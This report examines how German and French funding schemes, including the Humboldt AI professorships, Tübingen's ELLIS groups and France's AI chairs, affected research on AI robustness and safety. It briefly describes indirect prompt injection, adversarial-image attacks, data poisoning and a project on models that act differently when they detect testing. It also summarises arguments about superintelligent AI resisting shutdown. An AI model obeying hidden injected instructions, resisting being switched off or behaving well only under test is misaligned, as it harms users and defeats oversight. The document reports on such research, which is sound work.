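Platzer's car follows equations known in advance, but Schoellig studies robots that have to learn how they move. This normally takes trial and error, and some errors would break the robot. Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause proposed a way to avoid such damage in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). The robot starts with a rough model of its own motion, including how uncertain each prediction is, and a controller that works in a small range of situations. It experiments only where it could recover even if the model were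 wrong by as much as the stated uncertainty. Each experiment reduces the uncertainty, so the safe range grows. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated pendulum to balance without ever letting it fall. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the uncertainty estimates are not too low.

Schoellig did this work at Toronto, three years before the foundation chose her. Her group at Munich has added a new theme. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2025), by Brunke, Zhang, Römer and colleagues, with Schoellig as senior author, uses a language model to identify the unwritten rules of a household, such as not carrying a cup of water over a laptop. A filter then corrects the robot arm's movements so that it follows them. This is a little closer to alignment, because the robot has to respect wishes that nobody has stated. But the work did not depend on the move to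 Munich, because language models had improved enough in the meantime that a laboratory in Toronto could have used them just as well.

It's also unclear how much the Technical University of Munich needed the award. In *Angela Schoellig named Humboldt Professor for AI 2021*, it said that it already had about 60 professors with expertise in machine learning and AI and would soon hire more under Bavaria's programme.

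Rohrbach is the only holder whose official subject includes a word like "reliable". He works on models that combine images with language, and he was at Meta when Darmstadt nominated him. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), by Whitehead, Petryk, Shakib and colleagues, including Rohrbach, is about getting models that answer questions about photographs to decline when they would probably be wrong. The best models answered more than 71% of questions correctly. But when the researchers allowed only 1% of the given answers to be wrong, and relied on the models' own confidence scores, the models could answer fewer than 8% of the questions. In one case, a separate component trained to predict whether an answer was correct raised the share from 6.8% to 16.3%, which still left the model declining about five questions in six.

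That paper came out in the year of Rohrbach's selection, so he did not take up reliability because of the award. The award may still have made it a bigger part of his work. Much of his earlier research was about getting computers to describe pictures and videos, and his professorship now has reliability in its title. His is the only one of the three cases where the German post may have changed the recruit's research agenda, although he could have suggested the title himself.

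Rohrbach also came from a company, whereas Platzer and Schoellig moved between universities. Rohrbach's move therefore gave universities as a whole another group leader who trains doctoral students full time.

### Ethics and law

Müller, van Wynsberghe and Wachter study AI, but building or testing it is not their main work. Van Wynsberghe leads a laboratory on the environmental, social and economic costs of AI, according to the University of Bonn's *Aimee van Wynsberghe awarded in Berlin* (2022). Wachter's task in Potsdam is to steer a group of AI researchers towards fairness and explainability. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which Wachter wrote at Oxford with Mittelstadt and Russell, proposed telling a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the decision, such as a higher income. The method does not examine the inside of the model, so it falls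 outside the broad count.

Müller is the only holder with a substantial record on the risks of advanced AI. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The typical respondent expected the chance of AI that could do most human jobs to reach 50% between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence within another 30 years. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

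Müller has since criticised the standard argument for such a catastrophe. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), he and Michael Cannon break it into two premises. One is that AI may become so much more intelligent than people that they lose control of it. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligent system might pursue a worthless or harmful one. They argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. To escape human control in every area, a system would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals. The second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching a given goal. If so, the two premises don't together support the conclusion.

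Their opponents can answer that skill alone could make a system dangerous. If it plans well enough to stop people from switching it off, whether it can question its goal hardly matters, because it may have no reason to change that goal. This seems a strong reply, but the paper forces defenders of the argument to say which kind of intelligence they mean.

Both works belong in the narrow count by subject, so Müller is the only one of the 19 with a clear case for inclusion. He wrote them before he came to Erlangen, and they are a small part of his work.

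### The seven recommendations of 2023

In September 2023 the foundation convened its AI professors in Aachen, where they unanimously adopted the Humboldt Foundation's *Sieben Empfehlungen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI) an die Deutsche Bundesregierung* (2023). Of the 20 professors who signed, 17 held the AI award. The other three, Wil van der Aalst, Oliver Brock and Samarjit Chakraborty, signed as holders of the ordinary Humboldt Professorship, though Chakraborty had not yet taken his up. Two holders of the AI award are not among the signatories. The committee chose Wachter only in 2024, but it had already chosen Robinson in April 2023.

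The professors asked the government to:

1. take a broad view of AI when funding research, and include fields such as cognitive science, social science and ethics;
2. make Germany technologically independent in AI, with German and European spending to match that of the United States and China;
3. build computing and data centres specifically for AI, instead of extending existing supercomputers;
4. continue the Humboldt Professorships for AI and make sure that more candidates from other countries are nominated and accept;
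5. pay for AI projects that the European Research Council had judged worth funding but could not afford;
6. set up a body of AI researchers to advise the government at a high level;
7. consult the Humboldt professors themselves.

None of the seven recommendations mentions safety, robustness, interpretability or alignment. The first comes closest, with a reference to ethics. The omission is striking because the British government was due to host the first international summit on AI safety five weeks later. But the signatories, who included Platzer, Schoellig and Rohrbach, were writing about money and organisation, and they named no other technical branch of AI either. The document is therefore poor evidence of what they thought about safety. It does show that they appealed directly to the government without asking for safety funding. Some of their requests could still have helped safety research,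 since an interpretability researcher who wants to study large models needs the computers requested in the third recommendation.

Of the 34 people whom universities nominated for a Humboldt Professorship in any subject in 2022, 22 were originally from Germany. Platzer and Rohrbach both earned their doctorates there, in Oldenburg and Saarbrücken respectively, so the award paid for their return.

The government let the AI line end with Wachter's award. In December 2025 the foundation doubled the maximum for the ordinary professorship to €10 million (*More attractive funding for cutting-edge research*, 2025) and extended the standard period to seven years. A university recruiting a safety researcher from abroad can now offer up to twice as much, but its candidate has to compete with candidates from other fields, such as history and chemistry.

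## Tübingen: public chairs, Max Planck groups and private money in one place

Tübingen's only Humboldt Professor for AI, Peter Dayan, works mainly on neuroscience, but at least six other researchers there lead groups on robustness or alignment. Tübingen recruited four of them from elsewhere, and private donors funded those posts entirely or in large part. None of the six seems to be among the 150 professors in the federal count.

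### The AI centre and the Hector gift

The University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a publicly funded research institute, jointly run the Tübingen AI Center, one of the national competence centres. In October 2018, the university announced in *Tübingen to host one of four new Competence Centers for Machine Learning* that the federal research ministry would give the centre about €6.6 million over four years. This was a month before the government published its AI strategy, and the centre's theme was already robust learning. Its coordinator, Matthias Bethge, who was already a professor at the university, argued that people still draw the right conclusions when conditions change, whereas even advanced machines often fail to. For example, slight pixelation could get a violent picture past an upload filter.

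The first federal grant to the centre averaged less than €2 million a year. Since July 2022 the federal and state governments have paid the centre nearly €20 million a year, with no end date, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Permanent funding for AI competence centers in Germany*. But this money supports a broad programme, including climate research, clinical neuroscience and computer vision.

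The centre planned to fill eight full professorships and fifteen Max Planck research groups, according to idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*, and hoped a private gift would help it attract candidates. In December 2020 the donor, the foundation of SAP co-founder Hans-Werner Hector, promised up to €100 million over ten years for fellowships in Tübingen, according to ELLIS (2020), a European network of machine-learning researchers. The fellowships were to form the basis of a new ELLIS Institute. The state of Baden-Württemberg added €25 million and agreed to provide the institute's premises and administration, idw reported when the partners signed the agreement in January 2022.

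The institute started work in July 2023 and planned to recruit up to 15 group leaders. It is unclear whether these are the same 15 posts as in the centre's plan. The ELLIS groups also belong to the Max Planck institute, but its website lists them separately from the groups officially titled "Max Planck Research Group".

When Hector explained his gift, he mentioned medicine, production, climate protection and transport; he did not give the money for safety research. The gift is also hard to separate from public spending, because Chancellor Angela Merkel launched both together. The Max Planck Society's *A boost for artificial intelligence* describes a single package of several hundred million euros from the federal government, the state and the foundation. Hector may have given because governments were already building up the site, and his gift may have led them to spend more.

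### Six groups and their funders

| Leader | Employer | Who pays for the post | Start | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bethge | University | University | Before October 2018 | Computational neuroscience and machine learning |
| Matthias Hein | University | Bosch | 2018 | Machine learning |
| Wieland Brendel | ELLIS Institute | Hector Foundation, after several public funders | Team leader 2018, ELLIS September 2023 | Robust machine learning |
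| Jonas Geiping | Max Planck and ELLIS institutes | Hector Foundation | October 2023 | Safety and efficiency |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | ELLIS Institute | ELLIS Institute, mostly Hector money | September 2025 | AI safety and alignment |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | ELLIS Institute | Hector Foundation | October 2025 | Safe AI agents |

Hein had taught at Saarland University since 2011. The engineering company Bosch endowed his Tübingen chair with €5.5 million over ten years, according to Bosch's *Cyber Valley*, which describes his focus as reliable and comprehensible machine learning. The university announced his appointment in June 2018, five months before the federal strategy. Public money probably helped attract him too. By June 2024, the state had spent over €370 million on Cyber Valley, a regional research alliance between the state, universities, companies and the Max Planck Society. In Cyber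 Valley's *Young talent for artificial intelligence*, Hein praised the alliance for bringing in very good scientists, who then attract others.

Brendel's case is different because he was already in Tübingen when he became a Hector fellow in 2023. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he came as a postdoctoral researcher in Bethge's group, became a team leader at the AI centre in 2018 and won DFG funding for a junior research group in 2020. He moved to the Max Planck institute in 2022. The Hector money may have kept him in Tübingen. The centre says it has won researchers who also had offers from Berkeley and other leading universities, but it does not name the researchers.

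Safety appears more often in the names of the ELLIS groups than in the subjects of the university's professorships. The Tübingen AI Center's *Our team consists of 25 research groups with more than 300 scientists* lists 18 professors at the university, not counting honorary ones. Only one, Seong Joon Oh, has a subject that sounds like safety, "scalable trustworthy AI". The ELLIS Institute announced nine group leaders in 2023 and 2025. Three of their groups have "safe" or "safety" in their names, and Brendel's has "robust".

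These titles exaggerate the difference, since Hein's chair is simply in machine learning. The source of the money may also matter less than the kind of post. The ELLIS Institute recruited all nine after ChatGPT had made language model safety a busy field. The head of a new group can also name it after current research, whereas a professor may keep a chair's official subject for decades. If the federal government had paid for nine new groups in the same years and given their leaders the same freedom, it might have ended up with a similar mix.

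### Why defences against altered images looked better than they were

Hein's group helped change how researchers test defences against altered images. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. An attacker may change each colour value in each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within this limit.

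Nobody can calculate this share exactly for a large network in a reasonable time. Researchers instead attack the model and count the images it still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, because the model may mislabel some of those images under a better attack. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more effective than it is.

The usual attack, projected gradient descent, works out how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. It takes a step in that direction, pulls back any pixel past the limit, and repeats. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two weaknesses in this method. One is the fixed step size, since the best size varies from model to model. The other is the usual measure of error, the cross-entropy −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns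 to the right category.

When *p* is very close to 1, small changes to the image hardly affect the cross-entropy, and the computer may round the effect to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat scores of 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 4 for deer, which give cat a probability of 88%. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the model's decisions, but the computer now rounds *p* to 1. The attack gets stuck even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

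Croce and Hein proposed a measure that does not depend on the scale of the scores. For a correctly labelled image it is

−(*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*z*₁ − *z*₃),

where *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ are the three highest scores. For the cat it is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 4) = −0.4, and multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. The attack tries to raise it to zero, the point at which the second category draws level with the right one. Croce and Hein also made the step size adjust itself. It starts large and halves when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have increased the error, or when the best result has stopped improving.

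Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of the improved method, one with cross-entropy and one with the new measure. The third searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, alters randomly chosen squares of the image and uses only the model's output, so it can work even when the calculated directions are useless. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. The settings are the same for every model, so the inventors of a defence can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

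Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, not counting defences that use randomness. For all but one model, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. One defence from 2019 had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%. The improved attack gave 69.6% with cross-entropy but 29.7% with the new measure, and all four attacks together gave 26.9%. Even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had overestimated their defences, so carelessness was not the only cause of such errors.

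### The leaderboard then and now

In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues turned the test into a public ranking. They excluded defences that involve randomness, give attackers no usable gradient or solve a new optimisation problem for every image, because automatic attacks tend to overestimate how robust these defences are. They also invited outsiders to attack the ranked models, since AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. AutoAttack put one model's robust accuracy at 18.5%, but running Square Attack 30 times from different starting points reduced this to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack does noticeably better than the other attacks.

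On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, a well-known defence from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.0%, and the best entry from October 2020 has 65.9%. In April 2026 the top model had 73.7%, so an attacker could still fool it on more than a quarter of the images. An ordinary undefended model had 0%. Part of the improvement came from scale, as the top model's developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images.

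Progress on this ranking seems to have stalled, perhaps because many researchers have moved on to language models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the ranking's 98 defended models all date from 2018 to 2024. Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel calculated that the ten most robust models label 93.7% of such images correctly on average, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Croce and colleagues themselves warned that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe in use, because real attackers and accidents are not limited to tiny changes in pixels.

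Bosch endowed Hein's chair, but both papers also acknowledge DFG grants and federal money received through the Tübingen AI Center. The work would probably have gone ahead in some form without the AI strategy. In 2018 Hein, Andriushchenko and others had already published a paper on defences that misled the standard attack, and Brendel, Bethge and others had organised an international contest between attacks and defences. The centre's first federal grant also came before the strategy. The strategy more likely affected later work, through the centre's larger permanent budget.

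### The newer alignment groups

Andriushchenko moved from robustness work to the newer research on alignment. He did his master's degree at Saarland and Tübingen and his doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne, with fellowships from Google and the foundation Open Philanthropy. His Tübingen group works on aligning and testing AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own. AI companies including Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have used benchmarks he helped to write, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Maksym Andriushchenko*. His move from images to agents supports the broad count, at least with regard to skill in testing. Hein's presence may have helped to bring him back, though there is no direct evidence of this.

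Abdelnabi came from Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge. She had co-written the first paper to identify indirect prompt injection, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI assistant that reads the text follows them as if they came from its user. Her new group studies the safety of AI agents, including how they behave when working together and whether they might deceive people.

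Geiping moved to Tübingen from the University of Maryland in 2023. His group studies how tampered training data can corrupt a model, how to mark AI-generated text so that others can recognise it, and how attackers manipulate language models. He also studies whether such models can be made safe at all, and what "safe" would mean.

Abdelnabi, Geiping and Andriushchenko are group leaders outside the professorship programme, and all three had worked on AI security or safety before they moved. Abdelnabi came from a company, so her move added a group leader to public research. Geiping and Andriushchenko were postdoctoral researchers, and the new posts let them build their own groups. That may well have increased the total amount of safety research, even though neither was new to the field.

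It is too early to judge the output of the two groups that started in autumn 2025, and some of what their leaders published that year began elsewhere. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which Sivaprasad, Kaushik, Abdelnabi and colleagues presented that summer, found that when a language model chooses among options, it leans towards what it treats as ideal as well as what is common. A model asked for a typical amount of weekly exercise might name a figure between the average and a healthy amount. In an agent that makes decisions, such a bias could shift the outcome without anyone having asked for it.

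In February 2026 Andriushchenko was one of three chapter leads for the second International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). He oversaw the sections on what general-purpose AI can do now and may be able to do later. The report is a review by more than 100 experts, so his role in it is better evidence of his standing in the field than of new research in Tübingen.

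The three groups also have a joint project on test awareness, meaning a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. An agent might handle money carefully in a simulated bank because the account names look invented, but behave differently with real customers. The test would then be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in use. The researchers plan to look for signs of test awareness in the models' internal activity and to study how changing that activity affects behaviour. They will also train models to have a known flaw and check whether their methods find it. They have promised to publish the results and tools openly.

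The British government is paying for five full-time researchers on this project for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, funds Andriushchenko through a programme on trustworthy AI. It also funds Hein and Geiping through a programme on AI safety, apparently for a joint project. These grants come from abroad and are specifically for safety research, unlike the Bosch chair, the Hector fellowships and the centre's German public funding.

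## France's AI chairs and what the national auditors found

France paid for about 190 AI chairs in the first phase of its strategy, from 2018 to 2022. That is more than the 150 professorships Germany counts, but the French awards lasted only about four years at a time, and most seem to have gone to researchers already working in France. At least three chairs are mainly about the security or explanation of AI. The national auditors have examined the programme twice and focused more on its budgets and contracts than on its research subjects.

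### Two kinds of chair

Most of the chairs belonged to four interdisciplinary AI institutes, known as 3IA institutes, which an international jury chose in April 2019. According to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, the institutes had 150 chairs: 48 in Paris, 47 in Nice, 31 in Grenoble and 24 in Toulouse. The news site ActuIA puts the total at 149.

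The ANR awarded the other chairs to individual researchers, who could not belong to a 3IA institute, so the two groups don't overlap. According to the ANR's *National AI research strategy*, a jury of 30 experts from 13 countries chose 43 of 173 applications. However, in the French AI association AfIA's *Bulletin No 113* (2021), the official coordinating the national research programme counts 41. Perhaps two winners never took up their awards. The two groups together have between 190 and 193 chairs, depending on which figures one adds.

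### What the money paid for

An individual chair came with a grant of €400,000 to €600,000 over four years, according to the ANR's call for applications. The larger amount would pay for four or five doctoral students. The largest Humboldt Professorships for AI are worth nearly seven times as much per year as the largest of these grants.

The grant could pay a salary only to a holder without a permanent post. Permanent staff stayed on their existing salaries and could receive a bonus. The host institution did not have to create a permanent post, so a researcher who came to France on one of these grants might have had to look for another job after four years.

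At least half of the chair's budget had to come from the host institution or a co-funder, such as a company or a regional government. The salaries of the host's permanent staff counted towards this half. Suppose a university already spends a total of €100,000 a year on salaries for staff time devoted to the chair. Over four years this comes to €400,000, which is enough to match the smallest grant. The chair then has a budget of €800,000 on paper, but only the grant is new money.

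Holders had to spend at least half of their working time on the chair and keep all their research within its theme. They chose the theme themselves in 2019, in a proposal of up to ten pages that the jury then scored. A specialist in image compression who became interested in chatbot safety in 2023 would, at least on paper, have had to wait until the chair ended to study it. A French chair is therefore less likely to have led its holder to take up safety research than a Canadian one, which came with a promise of research freedom.

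The finances of the 3IA chairs are harder to separate from those of the institutes. The state gave the four institutes €74.5 million, which would be about €500,000 per chair if they had spent it only on chairs, but they also ran courses and projects with companies. Contributions from universities and industry brought their total budget to €251.5 million, according to ActuIA. The institutes funded 454 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, about three per chair.

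### What the individual chairs are about

The ANR accepted applications on any subject in AI. The jury scored the candidate's record, the project's originality and feasibility, its value to the host and its economic potential, among other things. Safety was not a criterion, though the agency invited proposals on ethics and the effects of AI on society.

The applicants' keywords give a rough idea of the research the jury could choose from. In a newsletter, the national computer science institute Inria (2019) reported that "machine learning" appeared 100 times in the 173 applications, medicine and health 30 times, ethics or responsibility 11 times and explainability eight times. Neither robustness nor verification was among the most common keywords. Even if all eight applications on explainability had succeeded, they would have made up less than a fifth of the chairs. But keywords probably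 understate the amount of safety work, because an applicant who studies robustness may list only "machine learning".

When Inria (2019) announced the first 40 winners in December, it listed 13 subjects, from robotics and finance to neuroscience and sustainable development. The closest to safety were security and ethics.

The chair that best fits the broad count is Teddy Furon's in Rennes, on the security of AI in defence. The field studies, for example, whether an enemy could paint a vehicle so that a drone's camera no longer recognises it. The Defence Innovation Agency co-funded the chair, according to the Rennes laboratory IRISA (2020). The agency had offered support for themes including the reliability of AI, its vulnerabilities and possible countermeasures. The clearest example of robustness research in an otherwise open competition was therefore on a subject that a funder had asked for.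 Furon might have applied anyway, but the offer gave him and others a reason to propose such work. Of the 173 applicants, 58 said that their projects could fit the agency's themes.

At least two chairs are about explaining AI systems. Pierre Marquis of the University of Artois uses logic to work out why a model reached a decision, and a chair at Télécom Paris focuses on explaining the systems that banks use to detect money laundering. The Télécom Paris chair is closer to the modest explainability described in policy documents, since a bank mainly needs to justify its decisions to customers and regulators.

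Other chairs include some safety research without being mainly about it:

- ANR's *BrAIN* describes a chair on learning from recordings of brain activity. One of its four aims is to keep models accurate when the data change, for example when a hospital uses different equipment.
- Rémi Gribonval's chair, which ENS de Lyon's *ANR IA Chairs* (2019) announced, is about the trade-offs between a model's usefulness, efficiency and trustworthiness.
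- The proposal in ANR's *Statistics, computation and Artificial Intelligence* starts from the weaknesses of deep learning, including that it is poor at representing uncertainty. This matters for safety because a model that can't tell when it is guessing can't ask a person for help.

ANR's *HUman-MAchine Affective INteraction & Ethics* describes a chair on how robots and chatbots might affect vulnerable people, such as young children. Both counts exclude this chair because its work is ethics research. Many chairs have little to do with safety. ANR's *Artificial Intelligence for All* describes one on making AI easier to use, and the other three chairs in Rennes are about imaging, robots that share control with people, and Earth observation.

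ANR's *ADvanced Submarine Intelligent Listening*, a proposal for a chair on analysing underwater sound, describes the chair as continuing several years of work by the same team. The selection criteria favoured such applicants because a team can most easily show that a project is feasible if it has already started it. The same probably applies to the safety chairs, in which case the grants mostly let researchers do more of the work they were already doing.

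None of these 12 chairs belongs in the narrow count. The sample is too small and unrepresentative to estimate a percentage for all 43 chairs. It also excludes the 3IA institutes, including Toulouse, which chose certifiable AI as a theme.

### The audits of 2023 and 2025

The Cour des comptes published its first audit in April 2023. It covered research and higher education, according to *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), a notice from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. The second audit, in November 2025, covered the whole strategy, including its second phase from 2023 to 2025. The auditors examined about 20 organisations and interviewed about 50 people. Most of their spending figures run to 30 June 2025.

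In 2023 the Cour des comptes credited the strategy with stopping France from falling behind in AI research. The auditors repeated this claim in 2025 without testing it by comparing France with a similar country that had no such programme. They also cited France's rise from 13th to fifth place in an international AI ranking between September 2024 and September 2025, but chairs that began around 2020 are unlikely to explain such a large rise in one year.

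The auditors had firmer evidence for their criticisms. They found that only 8% of the 3IA chair holders, about 12 people, were international. In Germany, 54 of the 150 AI professors came from abroad. The Cour concluded that France had attracted fewer foreign researchers than it had hoped. Some of the people involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with moving. Even if all 12 specialized in robustness or interpretability, they would account for only a small part of the safety research by France's chair holders.

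The chairs may have mattered more for keeping researchers in France than for attracting them from abroad. According to the Cour des comptes, French research organisations' first priority was to prevent their researchers from leaving, and the great majority of chairs went to people already in the country. But these findings don't show how many of those people would otherwise have left.

The Cour also considered the institutes' four-year funding period too short, especially compared with funding for similar centres in Germany. Tübingen's AI centre has permanent funding of nearly €20 million a year, while each 3IA institute received an average of less than €5 million a year from the national programme. The French institutes had other income, so the difference in total resources was smaller.

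Short-term funding especially harms research that is slow to produce results. A group verifying neural networks may need two or three years to build its software before it can publish much, and by then a four-year award is at least half over. The 3IA institutes also started slowly. The Cour says they were not fully active until 2021, by which time some of the 2019 research plans risked becoming outdated.

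The first phase is difficult to judge because the government did not evaluate it as a whole before starting the second. Officials had gradually stopped tracking indicators of progress. An international jury reviewed the 3IA institutes favourably in spring 2022, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. The Cour's audit was the most thorough evaluation of the research programme, but it appeared 17 months after the government announced the next phase. The Cour counted the 3IA chairs by institute and gave the share that were international, but it did not sort them by research subject.

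### IA Clusters: less money over fewer years

In November 2021 the government announced the IA Clusters, a scheme to succeed the 3IA institutes and bring in other centres. It later cut the budget from €450 million to €360 million and the duration from seven years to five. Average annual funding therefore rose from about €64 million to €72 million, but the centres lost two years of security, which the auditors had already found lacking.

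The ANR's *IA Cluster* dates the call for applications to June 2023, with one round for the four existing institutes and another for all other applicants. President Macron announced nine winners on 21 May 2024, according to News Tank's *IA Cluster de Paris a Nice les premiers projets laureats detailles* (2024). The state first committed money in November 2024, three years after announcing the scheme, though it gave the existing institutes temporary funding in the meantime.

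| Cluster | Location | 3IA institute before? | State funding | Specialities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Paris | Yes | €75 million | Health, society, digital humanities |
| MIAI | Grenoble | Yes | €70 million | Systems, energy, industry |
| Hi! PARIS | Paris region | No | €70 million | Economics, management, engineering |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Paris | No | €35 million | Law, society and ethics, health |
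| ENACT | Lorraine and Strasbourg | No | €30 million | Human–AI interaction, materials, health |
| DATAIA | Paris-Saclay | No | €20 million | Physics, cancer medicine |
| ANITI | Toulouse | Yes | €20 million | Aeronautics, transport |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Nice | Yes | €20 million | Health, environment |
| SequoIA | Rennes | No | €20 million | Cybersecurity, environment |

No cluster has safety as an official speciality. Toulouse and Rennes, whose specialities come closest, are among the four that received the least. There is no evidence that their subjects were the reason.

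The new chairs are less open than the old ones. The Cour says they depend on partnerships with industry and follow the strategy's long-term aims, which are energy-efficient AI, trusted AI and generative AI. These conditions could favour robustness research in aviation or medicine, where systems must be reliable to sell. Industrial partners would probably be harder to find for a chair on the long-term risks of advanced AI.

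The first chairs suggest a good deal of continuity. In November 2025, 3IA Côte d'Azur (2025) announced 14 chair holders and fellows, including ten whose chairs it had renewed. Their subjects include language understanding and the use of topology in machine learning. In Grenoble, the MIAI Cluster chose new chairs on subjects including language, architectural design and the legal professions, to add to 11 that the institute had created in 2023. It has also awarded two junior professorships and two industrial chairs.

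The ANR planned to measure the clusters' first results in 2026. One of the main targets is to raise the number of people trained in AI each year from about 39,000 in 2023 to more than 100,000 in 2030. A cluster could reach its share of this target without anyone in it working on safety.

### The chairs meant to create permanent posts

The Cour found that cluster funding mostly pays for temporary contracts and hourly teaching. It argued that competitive project grants are a poor way to build up university teaching because they can't pay for permanent academics. So a cluster can train a doctoral student in a area of safety research such as interpretability but can't offer her a permanent post afterwards, while a company laboratory often can.

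In May 2024 the government announced AI Faculty France, a €40 million scheme that would fund a chair only if the host created a permanent post. The scheme could have paid for about 65 chairs if each award had been the same size as those for the largest individual chairs. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed none of the money and had not chosen an agency to run the scheme. The government has since moved it to the third phase of the strategy, as part of a wider plan, announced in April 2025, to attract scientists to France.

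AI Faculty France would have resembled the German professorships more closely than any earlier French chair did. Universities could have used it to hire permanent specialists in robustness, although it would not have favoured safety.

### A research programme with chosen themes

France also funded AI research by subject. Its priority research programme for AI, known as PEPR IA, has a budget of €73 million and supports work on energy-efficient AI, trusted AI and the mathematical foundations of the field. It also reserves about €12 million for chairs meant to attract researchers, according to a presentation by the mathematician Gabriel Peyré, who helped select the programme's themes.

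Scientists, rather than ministers, chose these themes. According to *PEPR IA*, a history of the programme by LISN, a computer science laboratory near Paris, three scientists from public research organisations consulted the French AI community and received 252 replies. With the help of five experts, they picked nine topics, each of which had to have enough researchers behind it. A consortium then wrote a project on each topic, and the organisers sent the projects to the ANR in March 2022.

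Two of the nine projects, one on the foundations of robustness and the other on formal verification, clearly belong in the broad count. The nine projects share about €43 million. If each received an equal share, these two would have nearly €10 million, as much as 16 individual chairs with the maximum grant. By this rough measure, naming trusted AI as a theme added more to the broad count than the open competition for individual chairs did.

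It did less for alignment. The Cour says that the theme of trust was meant to help control the "risque d'emballement" (runaway risk). This may refer to AI systems getting out of control, and it is the closest the French programmes came to a narrow-count aim. But the requirement for an existing body of researchers worked against alignment, because few people in France were working on it in 2022. If organisers let researchers already in the field choose the targets, a targeted programme can reproduce the existing field just as an open one does.

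The consultation also failed to identify generative AI as a priority, according to the Cour. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the organisers had submitted the projects. This supports the German government's argument for broad funding. The French programme has tried to catch up by planning a call on the mathematics of generative AI. The state has also set aside €36 million for evaluating AI models and their security, mainly through a new institute called INESIA, but had committed none of it by June 2025.

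PEPR IA had by then involved 150 researchers and recruited 150 doctoral students. Conferences had accepted nearly 90 of its papers, two-thirds of them at leading venues. The 3IA institutes reported 1,471 publications, but they had more money and had been running longer, and their figure may include publications other than conference papers.

If all nine projects published at the same rate, about 20 of the 90 papers would be on robustness or verification. Those papers are easier to connect with a state decision than most chair holders' work is, because the programme's organisers chose the subjects and then paid for them. Some of the papers would have appeared without the programme, since French teams were already working on the topics the organisers picked.

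## Toulouse: chairs built around certifying AI for aircraft and transport

ANITI, the 3IA institute in Toulouse, made certifiable AI one of its main themes because many of its partners build or run systems whose failure can kill people. Of its first 24 chair holders, three worked mainly on safety in the broad sense and three more worked on it partly. But much of the city's robustness research came from DEEL, an older project with industry. ANITI doesn't seem to have had a chair on alignment.

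### Why aircraft makers want proofs

The institute's industrial partners include Airbus, the train maker Alstom, the car maker Renault and RTE, which runs France's high-voltage electricity grid. Many of their products need a regulator's approval. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can show that it meets this target with test flights alone. Engineers write down what each part of the software must do, trace the code back to these requirements and check it.

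This doesn't work for a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, because nobody can write down exactly what a runway looks like, and no engineer chose the network's millions of internal numbers one by one.

Research on robustness and explanation could fill part of the gap. A proof of robustness would cover changes to the image that nobody had tested. An explanation might reveal that a model recognises runways by the grass beside them, a shortcut that could fail at a desert airport. In *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a DEEL working group named robustness, explainability and verifiability among the main obstacles to certification.

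ANITI's researchers have also worked on a planned aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, which the institute's directors, Gratton and Redon (2024), list among its activities. Université de Toulouse's *ANITI, pionnier dans l'IA de confiance, devient un cluster labellisé par l’État* (2024) mentions methods for certifying the models in collision-avoidance systems, and others for detecting runways.

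### The first 24 chairs

ANITI's *General Overview* (2020) sorts the chairs into acceptable, certifiable and collaborative AI. The table lists the nine chairs whose holders worked on safety, fairness, ethics or law.

| Holder | Chair | Relevant work | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Michel Loubes | AI and robust methods in machine learning | Robustness, fairness | Main subject |
| Joao Marques-Silva | Deep learner explanation and verification | Interpretability, verification | Main subject |
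| Claire Pagetti | New certification approaches for critical AI systems | Verification | Main subject |
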